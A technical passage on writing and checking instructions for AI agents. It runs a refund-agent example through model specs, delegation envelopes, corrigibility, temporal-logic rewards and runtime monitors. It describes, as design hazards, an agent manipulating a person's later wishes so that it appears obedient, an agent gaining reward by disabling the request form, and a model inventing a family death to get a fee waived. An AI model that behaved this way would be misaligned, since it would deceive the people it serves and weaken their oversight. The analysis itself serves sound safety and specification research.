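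The proposal would have the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. It would not require perfect obedience to every law, and it would let agents take some legal risks. The article presents the case for the proposal as strongest where AI agents exercise government power, and as less certain in ordinary commerce, where the refund agent works.

### Documents that rank instructions

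A commercial agent receives instructions from several parties. The refund agent answers to the company that trained its model, the shop and, within limits, the customer. Some AI companies publish documents describing how their models should treat each party.

The September 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) gives the order of authority in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document, as Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline. Nothing in a conversation can override Root-level rules. The shop is the developer and the customer is the user, so a customer who writes "skip the approval" can't cancel A.

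OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this chain of command essentially unchanged. A user can still explicitly override a user-level principle, and even indirect signs that the user wants something else are enough to override a guideline.

A ranking of instructions resolves conflicts between them but doesn't cover cases that no instruction addresses, so OpenAI also tells its models how to interpret the instructions they are given. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in such cases. The revised Spec has five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In an example retold in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare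 job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgement. The January 2026 version has a few hard constraints, but otherwise Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and cultivate good judgement. In one example, a business tells Claude to answer only in formal English, and a customer then writes in French. The business may have wanted formality and not considered French speakers, or it may really have wanted English. If nothing else in the instructions settles it, Claude might reply formally in both languages. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue, and thinks the latest revision has widened the difference.

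Neither document is a specification in the sense used so far, since neither is precise enough to classify every complete run. A few absolute prohibitions are nearly that precise. The rest describes what to consider, and two careful readers could judge the same run differently. The documents also describe what the companies are aiming for. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec.

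### Limits of scope, and when to ask

An author can't list every case, so it may be easier to set limits within which the agent can act freely. OpenAI added this idea to the Spec in September 2025. The release notes compare the model to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, who may take only the actions and incur only the costs that the client has accepted.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several cases from the current Spec. In one, the model proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a time limit of 24 hours before booking a business trip to London. It must then stay within both limits, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. Sweeping instructions don't remove the model's limits either. In another case, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved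 travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must instead report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

Another user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The model still has to stop if a $900 invoice arrives with an unfamiliar account number. The wording of the permission covers that invoice, but a common kind of fraud uses invoices just like it.

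Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a formal version. They call the region a delegation envelope and define it by four conditions on each action a:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is the set of available actions. The condition σ holds if the action fits the task, ε if it rests on admissible evidence, π if it follows a permitted method, and ι if the agent has the institutional authority to take it. The agent acts freely inside the envelope and asks at its boundary. Outside the envelope, it either escalates to someone with more authority or does nothing.

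In one example, an employee's meeting has moved and an agent has to rebook the trip. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, but it asks first if the increase is close to that cap. It needs approval for an international flight.

An agent can't always tell whether the four conditions hold, so there is also a probabilistic version. An action is inside the envelope if the probability that all four hold is at least α(R(a)), where R(a) measures how serious the action is and the threshold α never falls as seriousness rises. An agent could draft a letter on a fairly weak guess about what the shop wants, but would need to be much surer before sending money.

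Armesto and Kolb add that steps which are each permitted can be forbidden in combination. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both for the same payment. The broken cup raises the same problem. Sending a replacement and paying an approved refund may each be within the agent's scope, but the shop wouldn't want both for one cup. An envelope that checks each action separately would miss the conflict.

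The framework is conceptual, with no experiment to test it. The definition also classifies actions only as inside or outside the boundary, so the designer still has to decide which actions are close enough to it that the agent should ask first. If the designer includes too many, the supervisor has to answer so many questions that delegating the refunds saves her no work.

Asking is also the wrong response to some kinds of uncertainty. If the refund agent doesn't know whether the cup has left the warehouse, it should look at the shipping record. It makes sense to ask the customer if her message is unclear, and the supervisor if the agent lacks authority. Armesto and Kolb match the remedy to the missing information in this way. They hypothesize that when a request is badly underspecified, getting the missing information works better than giving the model more time to think. Nobody has yet tested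 this with the benchmarks they propose.

### When the principles conflict

A document can also fail when two of its principles apply to the same case and require different things. Suppose a customer asks why the shop refused her refund, and the reason is a fraud check the shop keeps confidential. Honesty is a reason to tell her, but the shop's instruction is a reason not to.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such conflicts by generating more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and collecting responses from twelve leading language models. Responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly.

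The study found three kinds of defect in the documents: some principles contradicted each other, some passages were ambiguous, so models interpreted them differently, and others were too coarse to distinguish a good response from a mediocre one. Models from different families also systematically prioritized different values. So when the document doesn't cover a case, what happens to the shop's customer depends partly on which company's model the shop bought.

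The ratio alone doesn't show that the text is at fault, because a difficult dilemma could cause both disagreement and violations even if the document were perfectly clear. It also doesn't show how common violations are overall, and companies have since revised both their models and their documents. The practical suggestion is sounder. An author can test draft instructions on several models and look closely at the cases where they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because several models can make the same mistake, as some did when translating requirements into LTL.

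### The case for rules and the case for judgement

Rules make an agent predictable. The shop can read A, build an automaton from it and check every payment, and customers can't talk the automaton out of following A. Rules also keep decisions with the people who are entitled to make them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason for the chain of command. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow applicable instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy.

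Max Harms has tried to express part of this concern mathematically. He works on corrigibility, roughly an agent's property of letting its principal correct it. In one of his examples, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she orders, her meals are worth 70 on average. If they ignore the order, read her face and bring her favourite, she gets 80 every time.

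Harms nevertheless calculates that the second arrangement leaves her with no power. His measure keeps the order that Alice's real tastes produce, but replaces her tastes with random ones everywhere else they could have an effect, such as her facial expression. It then scores the resulting meal by her real tastes and subtracts the score she would get if the order came from random tastes too. A random meal is worth (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13. With obedient servants, her power is therefore 70 − 13, or about 57. With servants who read faces, both terms are 13 and her power is zero, because her order makes no difference to what she eats. Harms warns that his formulas are incomplete and should not be used in training, but the example shows that a person can lose influence over what happens even when an agent always guesses correctly what she wants.

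Defenders of judgement can reply that rules are predictable only in the cases their author thought about. Nobody at the shop would have predicted the extra refund for the cup. The agent also has information at step 5 that the author lacked when writing A, and a strict rule-follower ignores it.

However, a guess about what somebody wants is hard to inspect and may be wrong. It also gives customers something to argue about ("your boss would surely make an exception for me"). In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tries to avoid both a model that follows instructions only literally, which is of no use in cases people didn't anticipate, and a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgement with its own. The model may therefore point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

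This is sensible advice for angry emails. Mowshowitz objects that several considerations already support the answers in many of the new examples, so they are little help with hard cases. For an agent that handles money, the harm a mistake would do may be a better guide than a general preference for rules or for judgement. The shop can follow a clumsy letter with a better one, so it can leave the wording to the agent. A payment is hard to recover, so A should stay a rule. The agent can then use its judgement to be more cautious than A requires, but never less. It can hold back the refund for the cup, but it can't decide to pay a deserving customer without approval.

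### Monday's order and Tuesday's

People often change their instructions. If on Monday the shop requires approval for every refund, and on Tuesday it exempts refunds under $20, the agent should follow Tuesday's instruction. The law of agency supports this, since a principal can withdraw authority and the agent must go by its understanding at the time it acts. Whether the agent can still meet all its commitments after a change is a separate question.

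Interpretation gets harder when an earlier instruction is about what the user will want later. In a case from the Spec that Clubic reports, a user has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask him once and order it if he confirms. If he asks for cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without asking, because this isn't what he was worried about. The model should follow the later request in both cases, and the earlier instruction justifies at most a question.

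Harms uses an example in which the person gives no order. On Monday, Max wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but he is wary of self-modification and doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to bring this about. Harms thinks a corrigible agent should leave this wish alone and follow Max's instructions, even if his mistrust is unfounded. An agent that tried to give Monday's Max whatever he wanted might manipulate him into wanting to exercise. On Tuesday he would then sincerely ask for a training plan, and the agent would appear perfectly obedient when it followed this latest order.

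So the agent should follow the latest order only if it didn't produce that order itself. Harms hasn't found a satisfactory way to define this condition. One of his attempts penalises any difference between the person's values if the agent acts and their values if it doesn't. That would also discourage the agent from discussing the history of philosophy, since the person might learn something and change their mind.

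Harms also shows what goes wrong if an agent gives every moment equal weight. Suppose it aims to empower its principal on average over all times, and on Monday the principal orders as many paperclips as possible. The agent gives Monday's wishes as much weight as Tuesday's, so no number of later retractions cancels the order. Harms doesn't see this as purely a defect, because it would also protect a good order if a brain tumour later damaged the principal's judgement. He still prefers to give the present much more weight. For the refund agent this seems clearly right, because a mistyped instruction that can't be withdrawn is a greater danger to a shop than a supervisor's illness.

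A new instruction can leave it unclear whether an earlier one still applies. Suppose the owner says "no refund over $100 without me" on Monday and "clear the backlog today" on Tuesday. If the backlog includes a $300 refund, she may have lifted the limit or forgotten it. Lawyers have a maxim that a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one. Following that maxim, the agent clears everything up to $100 and sends her the rest for approval. If she did mean to lift the limit, she loses a few minutes.

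### The cup and the refund

At step 5 the cup is on its way and the supervisor has just approved a refund. The ranking of instructions doesn't help, because the shop's and the customer's requests don't conflict. The customer accepted the cup, and the supervisor answered the request she had seen.

The purpose of the refund counts against paying. So does the agency test, because the agent knows the supervisor had not heard about the cup and can't reasonably read her approval as permission to give the customer both. The agent could also check the shop's returns page for guidance. Since October 2025, according to its release notes, OpenAI has allowed models to treat such tool outputs as having implicit authority in some cases, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A page reading "replacement or refund" would support withholding the refund.

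The agent still shouldn't cancel the refund on its own, since the shop may have reasons to be generous, for instance if this is the customer's third broken cup. It should tell the supervisor that a replacement has gone out and ask whether she still wants to pay the refund. Waiting for her answer does little harm, because C's deadline applied to the reply and the agent met it at step 2. If she doesn't answer, the agent should hold the refund, since a late refund is easier to correct than a mistaken one.

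Afterwards the shop might add a fourth instruction, "one remedy per request". The agent could then handle the next similar case without asking. But if a customer's replacement cup arrived broken and the agent counted her second message as part of the same request, the instruction would prevent it from doing anything more for her.

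## Turning an instruction into a reward for learning

An agent has to understand words to work out whether a customer with a replacement cup should also get a refund, but reinforcement learning can train an agent that doesn't understand any. After each step, a program gives the agent a number, called the reward. Over many practice runs, called episodes, the agent adjusts its strategy to collect more reward. For such an agent to follow an instruction, someone has to turn the instruction into rewards.

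The standard model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the number for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the rewards and probabilities depend on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

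### Why the current state is not enough

Suppose the refund agent's state is the order page on its screen, and the page doesn't show whether the supervisor has approved the refund. Compare two traces:

request, lookup, approval, payment

request, lookup, payment

In both cases, the agent makes the payment in the same state and with the same action, so it gets the same reward. If that reward is positive, the agent does best to pay at once, because waiting for approval only discounts the reward. If it is negative, the agent does best never to pay. Adding a reward for the approval doesn't help if the supervisor sends her decision whether or not the agent has already paid.

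If the page had an approval field, a reward of −1 for paying while the field is empty would express instruction A. The instructions that a Markov reward can express therefore depend on what the designer puts in the state. An automaton already contains the memory that an instruction needs, so the designer doesn't have to add a field for every instruction by hand.

### Adding the automaton to the state

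The usual repair pairs the environment's state s with the automaton's state q. The reward then depends on (s, q), and so does the agent's strategy. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the name *reward machine* for an automaton with a reward attached to each transition. For the version of A in which each payment uses up an approval, the machine could look like this:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
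|---|---|---|---|
| Awaiting approval | Approval | Approved | 0 |
| Awaiting approval | Payment | Broken | −1 |
| Approved | Payment | Awaiting approval | +1 |

All other events leave the state unchanged and give a reward of 0. The two payments that looked alike on the order page now happen in different states and receive different rewards. The shop has to add the +1 itself, because A never requires a payment.

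LTL2Action, the system by Vaezipoor and colleagues, uses the formula itself as the memory. At each step, the agent receives the environment's state and the remainder of the formula left by progression. The reward is +1 if the remainder becomes *true* and −1 if it becomes *false*, either of which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best strategy using only the state and the remainder earns the same expected discounted return as the best strategy using the entire history. Because the formula is an input, a single agent can also learn to follow many instructions, including some it did not see in training.

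This reward scheme can have odd effects on simple instructions. The basic version of A becomes *true* as soon as approval arrives, so the agent would receive +1 for getting approval, and the episode would end before the agent paid anyone.

### Progressing B through the refund session

Instruction B, G(request → F reply), needs two more progression rules, both of which follow from the one for "until":

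prog(σ, F φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ

prog(σ, G φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ

At step 1 a request arrives without a reply. The condition "request" is true, so the inner formula reduces to F reply, and the second rule keeps B for later requests. The remainder is F reply ∧ B. The rest of the session goes as follows:

| Step | Event | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | B |
| 1 | Request | F reply ∧ B |
| 2 | Lookup | F reply ∧ B |
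| 3 | Approval | F reply ∧ B |
| 4 | Payment | F reply ∧ B |
| 5 | Reply | B |

The remainder never becomes *true* or *false*, because another request could always arrive. Under LTL2Action's rule, the agent would get a reward of 0 at every step whether it answered every customer or none.

If sessions end, the shop can give a reward of +1 at the end if the remainder is B, and −1 if it still contains F reply. If the service never closes, the shop can reward every step at which B's automaton is in the state "nothing owed". That encourages quick replies, but an agent that could switch off the request form would get the most reward by doing so, and would still comply with B, since it would never owe anyone a reply.

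Giving the agent everything that remains of the formula, not only the next subgoal, matters when early choices rule out later ones. Vaezipoor and colleagues describe a small grid with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. The task is either to visit blue and then red or to visit blue and then green, each with equal probability. An agent that knows only "go to blue" picks the wrong room half the time, while one that receives the whole formula can always pick the right one.

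### Instructions that no Markov reward expresses

The repair works for instructions that sort traces into good and bad, but people may also care about the strategy itself. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues considered defining a task as a set of acceptable strategies, a ranking of strategies, or a ranking of traces. The rankings may leave some pairs unordered. For each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or correctly report that none exists.

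*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers tasks specified as a set of acceptable strategies. It shows that some reward makes exactly those strategies optimal if and only if the set consists of all strategies that use only permitted actions, where the permitted actions are listed separately for each state. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test. If going left everywhere and going right everywhere are both optimal, then left and right are both optimal in every state, so any mixture of the two is also optimal, even though the instruction forbids it.

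The shop would have this problem with a rule to treat customers alike. Suppose the agent may either refund or refuse late returns, as long as it does the same for online and in-store purchases. Any Markov reward that makes both of these strategies optimal also makes it optimal to refund one group and refuse the other.

More memory can solve this. If the state records how the agent treated the first customer, the reward can penalise treating the next one differently. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise reports that a simple way of constructing states resolves one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the acceptable strategies are those that choose different actions in two states.

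No Markov reward can make acting at random the only optimal strategy, even if the designer enlarges the state to include memory. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then playing rock every time is optimal too. A shop that wants its agent to audit one refund in ten at random, so that nobody can predict which, can't get this from a reward alone. An LTL formula can't express this instruction either, because it is true or false of each trace separately.

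Another counterexample concerns states the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes a version in which the only acceptable strategy takes action a₂ in the first state and a₁ in the second. An agent that takes a₂ in the first state never reaches the second, so it earns the same reward whatever it would have done there. A reward for what happens can't distinguish agents that differ only in what they would do in a situation that never arises.

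### What discounting does to compliance

Even when a reward expresses the right goal, the discount factor can change which strategy is best. Suppose the shop gives a single reward of 1 when the agent has obtained approval for a refund and paid it. Strategy S1 collects receipts and photographs before asking the supervisor, and reaches the goal with probability 0.9 after 50 steps. Strategy S2 asks her at once and reaches it with probability 0.6 after 2 steps. Each strategy's score is its probability of success multiplied by γ to the power of the number of steps:

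| Discount factor | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 × 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.07 | 0.6 × 0.95² ≈ 0.54 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.86 | 0.6 × 0.999² ≈ 0.60 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, the agent learns S2, the strategy that achieves the goal less often. Above about 0.992, it learns S1 instead, but no discount factor below 1 prevents the problem in every task. At 0.999, for example, the agent still learns S2 if S1 needs more than 407 steps.

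Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *DeepLTL*, discuss an alternative called eventual discounting. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time the automaton is in an accepting state, and the discount applies only to these visits, so the steps between them cost nothing. S1 then scores half as much again as S2 at any discount factor. For a general formula, the agent's probability of compliance falls short of the best possible by at most

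2 log(1/γ) × O

where O is the largest number of accepting visits that any strategy makes, on average, in runs that end up violating the formula. For "eventually reach the goal", O is zero, because a run that fails never visits an accepting state, so the agent loses nothing. For B the guarantee can be empty. A strategy that answers a thousand customers and then ignores everyone violates B after at least a thousand accepting visits. Even with γ = 0.999, the bound is then about 2, and no two probabilities differ by more than 1.

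Eventual discounting also gives the agent no reason to hurry. Jackermeier and Abate instead discount every step, accepting a somewhat lower chance of compliance in return for speed. For the refund agent, it would be better to write the deadline into the instruction, as C does. A late reply is then a violation, and the discount factor doesn't have to encode the shop's preferences about waiting times.

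### What a learner can guarantee

The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities beforehand and has to estimate them from experience. The usual standard for guaranteeing a good strategy from limited experience is called "probably approximately correct". For any ε and δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a strategy whose value is within ε of the best. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

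Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a learner can meet this standard for an LTL formula if and only if the formula has a bounded horizon. A formula has a bounded horizon if, for some number H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it.

Their example has three states: a start g, a goal h and a trap q. In one environment, action a₁ leads from g to h with probability p, and action a₂ leads from g to q with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays in g. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. The instruction is to reach h eventually. An agent that always takes the right action is certain to reach h, and one that always takes the wrong action is certain to end in q.

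The agent has to leave g at least once to learn which environment it is in. The probability that this happens in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million and N is a thousand, that is about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases, the agent can only guess which environment it is in. Increasing N doesn't solve the problem, because for any N, p can be so small that the agent is still unlikely to leave g. The instruction "never enter q" has the same problem.

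So the theorem covers safety properties like A as well as liveness properties like B. It also covers C when the service runs forever, because a violation could come at any time. It assumes that traces are infinite and that the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities, and it concerns guarantees that hold in every environment. The result holds even if the learner can try any action in any state without having to get there first. An agent might still do very well in most environments, but nobody could prove it from the samples alone.

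Each of these assumptions suggests a way to get a guarantee back. If the shop ends every session after at most 50 steps, all three instructions have a bounded horizon. Knowing something about the environment also helps. If the agent knew that p was at least 0.01, 459 attempts would give it a 99% chance of seeing at least one exit from g. Yang and colleagues also list methods that give a confidence interval, which may be too wide to be useful, and methods that replace the formula with a similar objective.

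Discounted reward is an objective with such guarantees. In the example where p is one in a million, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the difference in reward between always choosing the right action and always choosing the wrong one to about 0.00002. An agent that guesses wrong is therefore nearly optimal by this measure, even though it is certain to violate the instruction. Discounting makes the problem learnable by giving almost no weight to the distant future, which is also why S1 lost to S2.

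### Experiments with agents that follow formulas

A good score doesn't show that an agent is following its instructions. In *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) tested GATA, then a leading agent for such games, on a cooking game that tells the player to read a recipe and follow it. GATA opened the cookbook in at most 15% of the test games. When the researchers retrained it without the instructions, it scored about the same. They then translated the instructions into an LTL formula. At each step they gave the agent the part of the formula it had yet to satisfy, and they added a reward for completing the formula. These changes improved the agent's performance.

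More recent work trains one agent on many formulas and tests it on formulas it has never seen. Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL builds the automaton for a new formula and finds all the paths through it that satisfy the formula. It turns each path into a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid, picks the sequence the agent is most likely to complete, and follows it until the automaton changes state.

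Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on 16 formulas in three simulated environments: a grid of letters, a robot moving among coloured zones, and a plane with overlapping regions. The share of episodes that satisfied the formula varied by formula, from 86% to 100% for DeepLTL, 7% to 100% for LTL2Action, and 0% to 100% for GCRL-LTL, which pursues one subgoal at a time.

DeepLTL's search becomes too slow when the automaton is large. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) presents SemLTL, which labels each automaton state with the formulas that remain to be satisfied and constructs a state only when the agent reaches it. On one set of tasks in the letter grid, the automata averaged 1,072 states, and SemLTL constructed about seven of them per episode.

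*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) presents StructLTL, a method designed for environments where many propositions can be true at once. In its warehouse tests, an agent moves crates and vases between regions. In one task, the agent must take a crate to region B without putting it down on the way. StructLTL succeeded in 95% of episodes, DeepLTL in 67% and LTL2Action in 41%.

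| Success rate | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, simple formulas | 67% | 98% | SemLTL 98% |
| Letter grid, very large automata | 12% | No action within 600 seconds | SemLTL 91% |
| Letter grid, "whenever t, respond" | 74% | No action within 600 seconds | SemLTL 100% |
| Coloured zones, 8 formulas | 18–91% | 78–96% | StructLTL 92–99% |
| Warehouse, 10 formulas | 6–98% | 52–99% | StructLTL 80–99% |

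The "whenever t, respond" tasks are the closest to instruction B, though they end once the agent reaches a final goal. The newer systems didn't always score highest. On one warehouse formula, StructLTL scored 80%, while DeepLTL scored 88% and a variant of GenZ-LTL, another system that handles one subgoal at a time, scored 93%. But GenZ-LTL did badly where the agent has to look ahead. In the zone tests, entering a purple zone makes all green zones disappear. On the three formulas where this mattered most, GenZ-LTL scored 49% to 65%, compared with 92% to 94% for StructLTL.

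Jackermeier and colleagues also checked whether StructLTL could handle new combinations. They trained it in the warehouse on conditions joining at most two propositions and tested it on conditions joining three. It succeeded in 77% to 97% of episodes, compared with 4% to 78% for DeepLTL.

These results are encouraging, but they are still far from a working refund agent. In all these tests, the software gives the agent the exact truth value of every proposition, which a shop can do for payments but not for a proposition like "the customer is satisfied". A success rate also counts violations and unreached goals alike as failures, although the shop would mind an unapproved payment much more than an unfinished case. For tasks with no end, the researchers count how often the agent completes a cycle of the automaton within a fixed time. This is probably the best they can do, since no finite test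 can show that an agent will keep responding forever.

### What an agent must have learned to do this

If an agent does well on many such instructions, one can infer something about what it has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider goals made of up to n subgoals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of this kind, an agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They prove that its strategy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

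√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if n is 51 and about 0.03 if n is 501. Agents that can follow longer instructions must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment, even if nobody trained them to predict anything.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals and observing which one it pursues. For example, one could offer the refund agent a choice between predicting that the supervisor will approve at most k of its next hundred requests and predicting that she will approve more than k. A competent agent chooses the more likely prediction. Repeating this with different values of k shows where its choice switches, and so roughly how often it "expects" her to approve.

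Richens and colleagues show that the result doesn't extend to an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals, because one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its strategy. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method also worked for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

The theorem shows that the strategy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A shop's agent can't see what the supervisor is thinking and can't reliably recover a payment it has sent.

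## Judging a run that is not finished

After step 2 of the refund session, the customer has asked for her money, the agent has looked up the order, and nobody has replied to her. If the session ended there, the agent would have broken B, which requires a reply to every request, but if the session continues, the agent has done nothing wrong yet. A checker that can answer only "true" or "false" has to pick one of these readings.

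For a complete plan, "true" and "false" are enough. Dantas and colleagues count a plan as satisfying a property if the finite trace it produces satisfies the formula, which makes sense because a plan, as they define it, has a last action. The same test works poorly on a prefix. "Look up the order" is a bad plan for handling a request but an ordinary first step, and a checker that returned "false" after it would raise an alarm in nearly every session. Returning "true" until something goes wrong also loses information. The shop would want to know whether A can still be broken. A payment would break it before the approval and nothing can break it afterwards, but the checker would return "true" in both cases.

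### True, false or inconclusive

Runtime verification is the study of monitors, programs that read a trace as it grows and give a verdict after each step. A monitor sees only events, so it also works on a system whose insides nobody can read, such as a language model. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts for a prefix u and a formula φ:

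- *true* if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- *false* if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- *inconclusive*, written "?", in all other cases.

Their worked example resembles A. A C++ program sets up some of its objects before its main part starts, in an order the language leaves undefined. If one of these objects starts a parallel thread too early, the thread may need something that does not exist yet. The rule is therefore ¬spawn U init, or "start no thread until initialisation is complete". Its monitor has three states. It outputs "?" until one of the two events happens, then "true" if initialisation finished first or "false" if a thread started first. It can then stop, because no later event will change the verdict.

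*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), by the same researchers, names two requirements that these verdicts meet. *Impartiality* means that a monitor must not answer "true" or "false" while some continuation would still lead to the opposite result, which no logic with only two values can satisfy. *Anticipation* means that the monitor must answer "true" or "false" as soon as every continuation would lead to that same result.

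To get the verdict, Bauer and colleagues build one automaton for φ and another for ¬φ, and mark the states from which each can still accept some infinite continuation. They then run both on the prefix. If the automaton for φ can no longer be in a marked state, the verdict is "false". If the automaton for ¬φ can no longer be in one, the verdict is "true". Otherwise it is "?". In the worst case, the full monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but their implementation avoids the second exponential by building the monitor's states only as the trace reaches them.

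Cheaper methods can miss the earliest moment. Suppose the shop adds to B a rule that the agent must never write to a customer who has asked for silence. A customer requests a refund and then asks for silence. What remains of the formula now includes

F reply ∧ G ¬reply,

which no continuation satisfies, so the exact verdict is "false". The rewriting rules of progression don't reveal this. After each step without a reply they leave the same remainder, and they reduce it to *false* only if the agent writes. Xiao and colleagues, whose monitor uses progression, point out that its reports of permanent violations are always correct but may come late.

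The example also shows that the verdict on a whole formula does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. F reply and G ¬reply are each inconclusive, but their conjunction is false. Bauer and colleagues concluded that the three-valued verdict cannot be defined step by step from a formula's components. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues that this holds only if "?" is a third truth value, and treats "?" instead as a placeholder for a prefix that has no truth value yet. One can still build up the meaning of the whole formula by keeping the set of traces for each component instead of a single verdict. If a shop runs a separate monitor for each rule, every monitor may return "?" even when the rules are already impossible to satisfy together.

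### Satisfied so far and violated so far

The verdict "?" covers very different situations. For B, it applies both to an agent that has answered all its customers and to one with ten customers waiting. Bauer and colleagues therefore proposed a four-valued logic called RV-LTL. It keeps "true" and "false" unchanged but replaces "?" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on whether the prefix would satisfy the property if the trace ended there.

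A "presumably" verdict contains no information about what the agent is likely to do, although the word suggests a forecast. "Satisfied so far" and "violated so far" are better names, though "violated so far" is still a little too strong, since it means only that the instruction would be violated if the run stopped here.

For sessions that end, one can read the four verdicts off the automata for A, B and C. Xiao and colleagues use a version of the definition in which continuations are finite. If the automaton can reach only accepting states from its current state, the verdict is settled as satisfied. If it can reach none, the verdict is settled as violated. In between, the instruction is satisfied so far if the current state is accepting and violated so far if it isn't. On the refund session, this gives:

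| Step | Event | A: no payment before approval | B: reply to every request | C: reply within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | Open, satisfied so far | Open, violated so far | Open, satisfied so far |
| 2 | Lookup | Open, satisfied so far | Open, violated so far | Open, satisfied so far |
| 3 | Approval | Settled, satisfied | Open, violated so far | Open, satisfied so far |
| 4 | Payment | Settled, satisfied | Open, violated so far | Settled, violated |
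| 5 | Reply | Settled, satisfied | Open, satisfied so far | Settled, violated |

A three-valued monitor would print "?" wherever the table has "open". It would give B the same verdict at all five steps, so its output would not show the reply at step 5.

At any step, one can ask whether the agent has complied so far, whether some continuation would comply, whether the agent can bring about such a continuation, and whether it will. The verdicts cover only the first two questions. At step 3, for example, C is satisfied so far, although the agent's strategy is to pay next and miss the deadline.

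Small choices in a formula matter more with four values than with three. If A used a plain until, ¬pay U approve, it would be violated so far at steps 1 and 2, because a session that ended there would contain no approval. The three-valued monitor gives "?" for both versions of A until an approval or a payment comes. Similarly, replacing N with X in C doesn't change its meaning on infinite traces, but with X, C is violated so far at steps 1 to 3. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that formulas that are equivalent in ordinary LTL can receive different verdicts in RV-LTL.

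The papers also use the symbol ⊤ with a subscript p for opposite things. In RV-LTL it means "presumably true", so the verdict can still change, while Xiao and colleagues use it for "permanently true".

### What a deadline does

B and C both require a reply, but they give opposite verdicts on the reply at step 5. Because C adds a deadline, its monitor either detects a reply or reports a conclusive violation within three steps of any request, unless the session ends first. B's monitor can only report that a reply is outstanding, however long the customer has waited.

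The drawback is that C fails a run that did the whole job one step late. The customer got her money and her letter, and the supervisor approved the payment before it went out, but the record still shows a permanent failure. The same run would have passed with a deadline of four steps, but the shop would then learn of each missed reply one step later. Every deadline involves this trade-off. It is probably best to base the deadline on when a late reply starts to do harm, and to accept that some harmless runs will fail.

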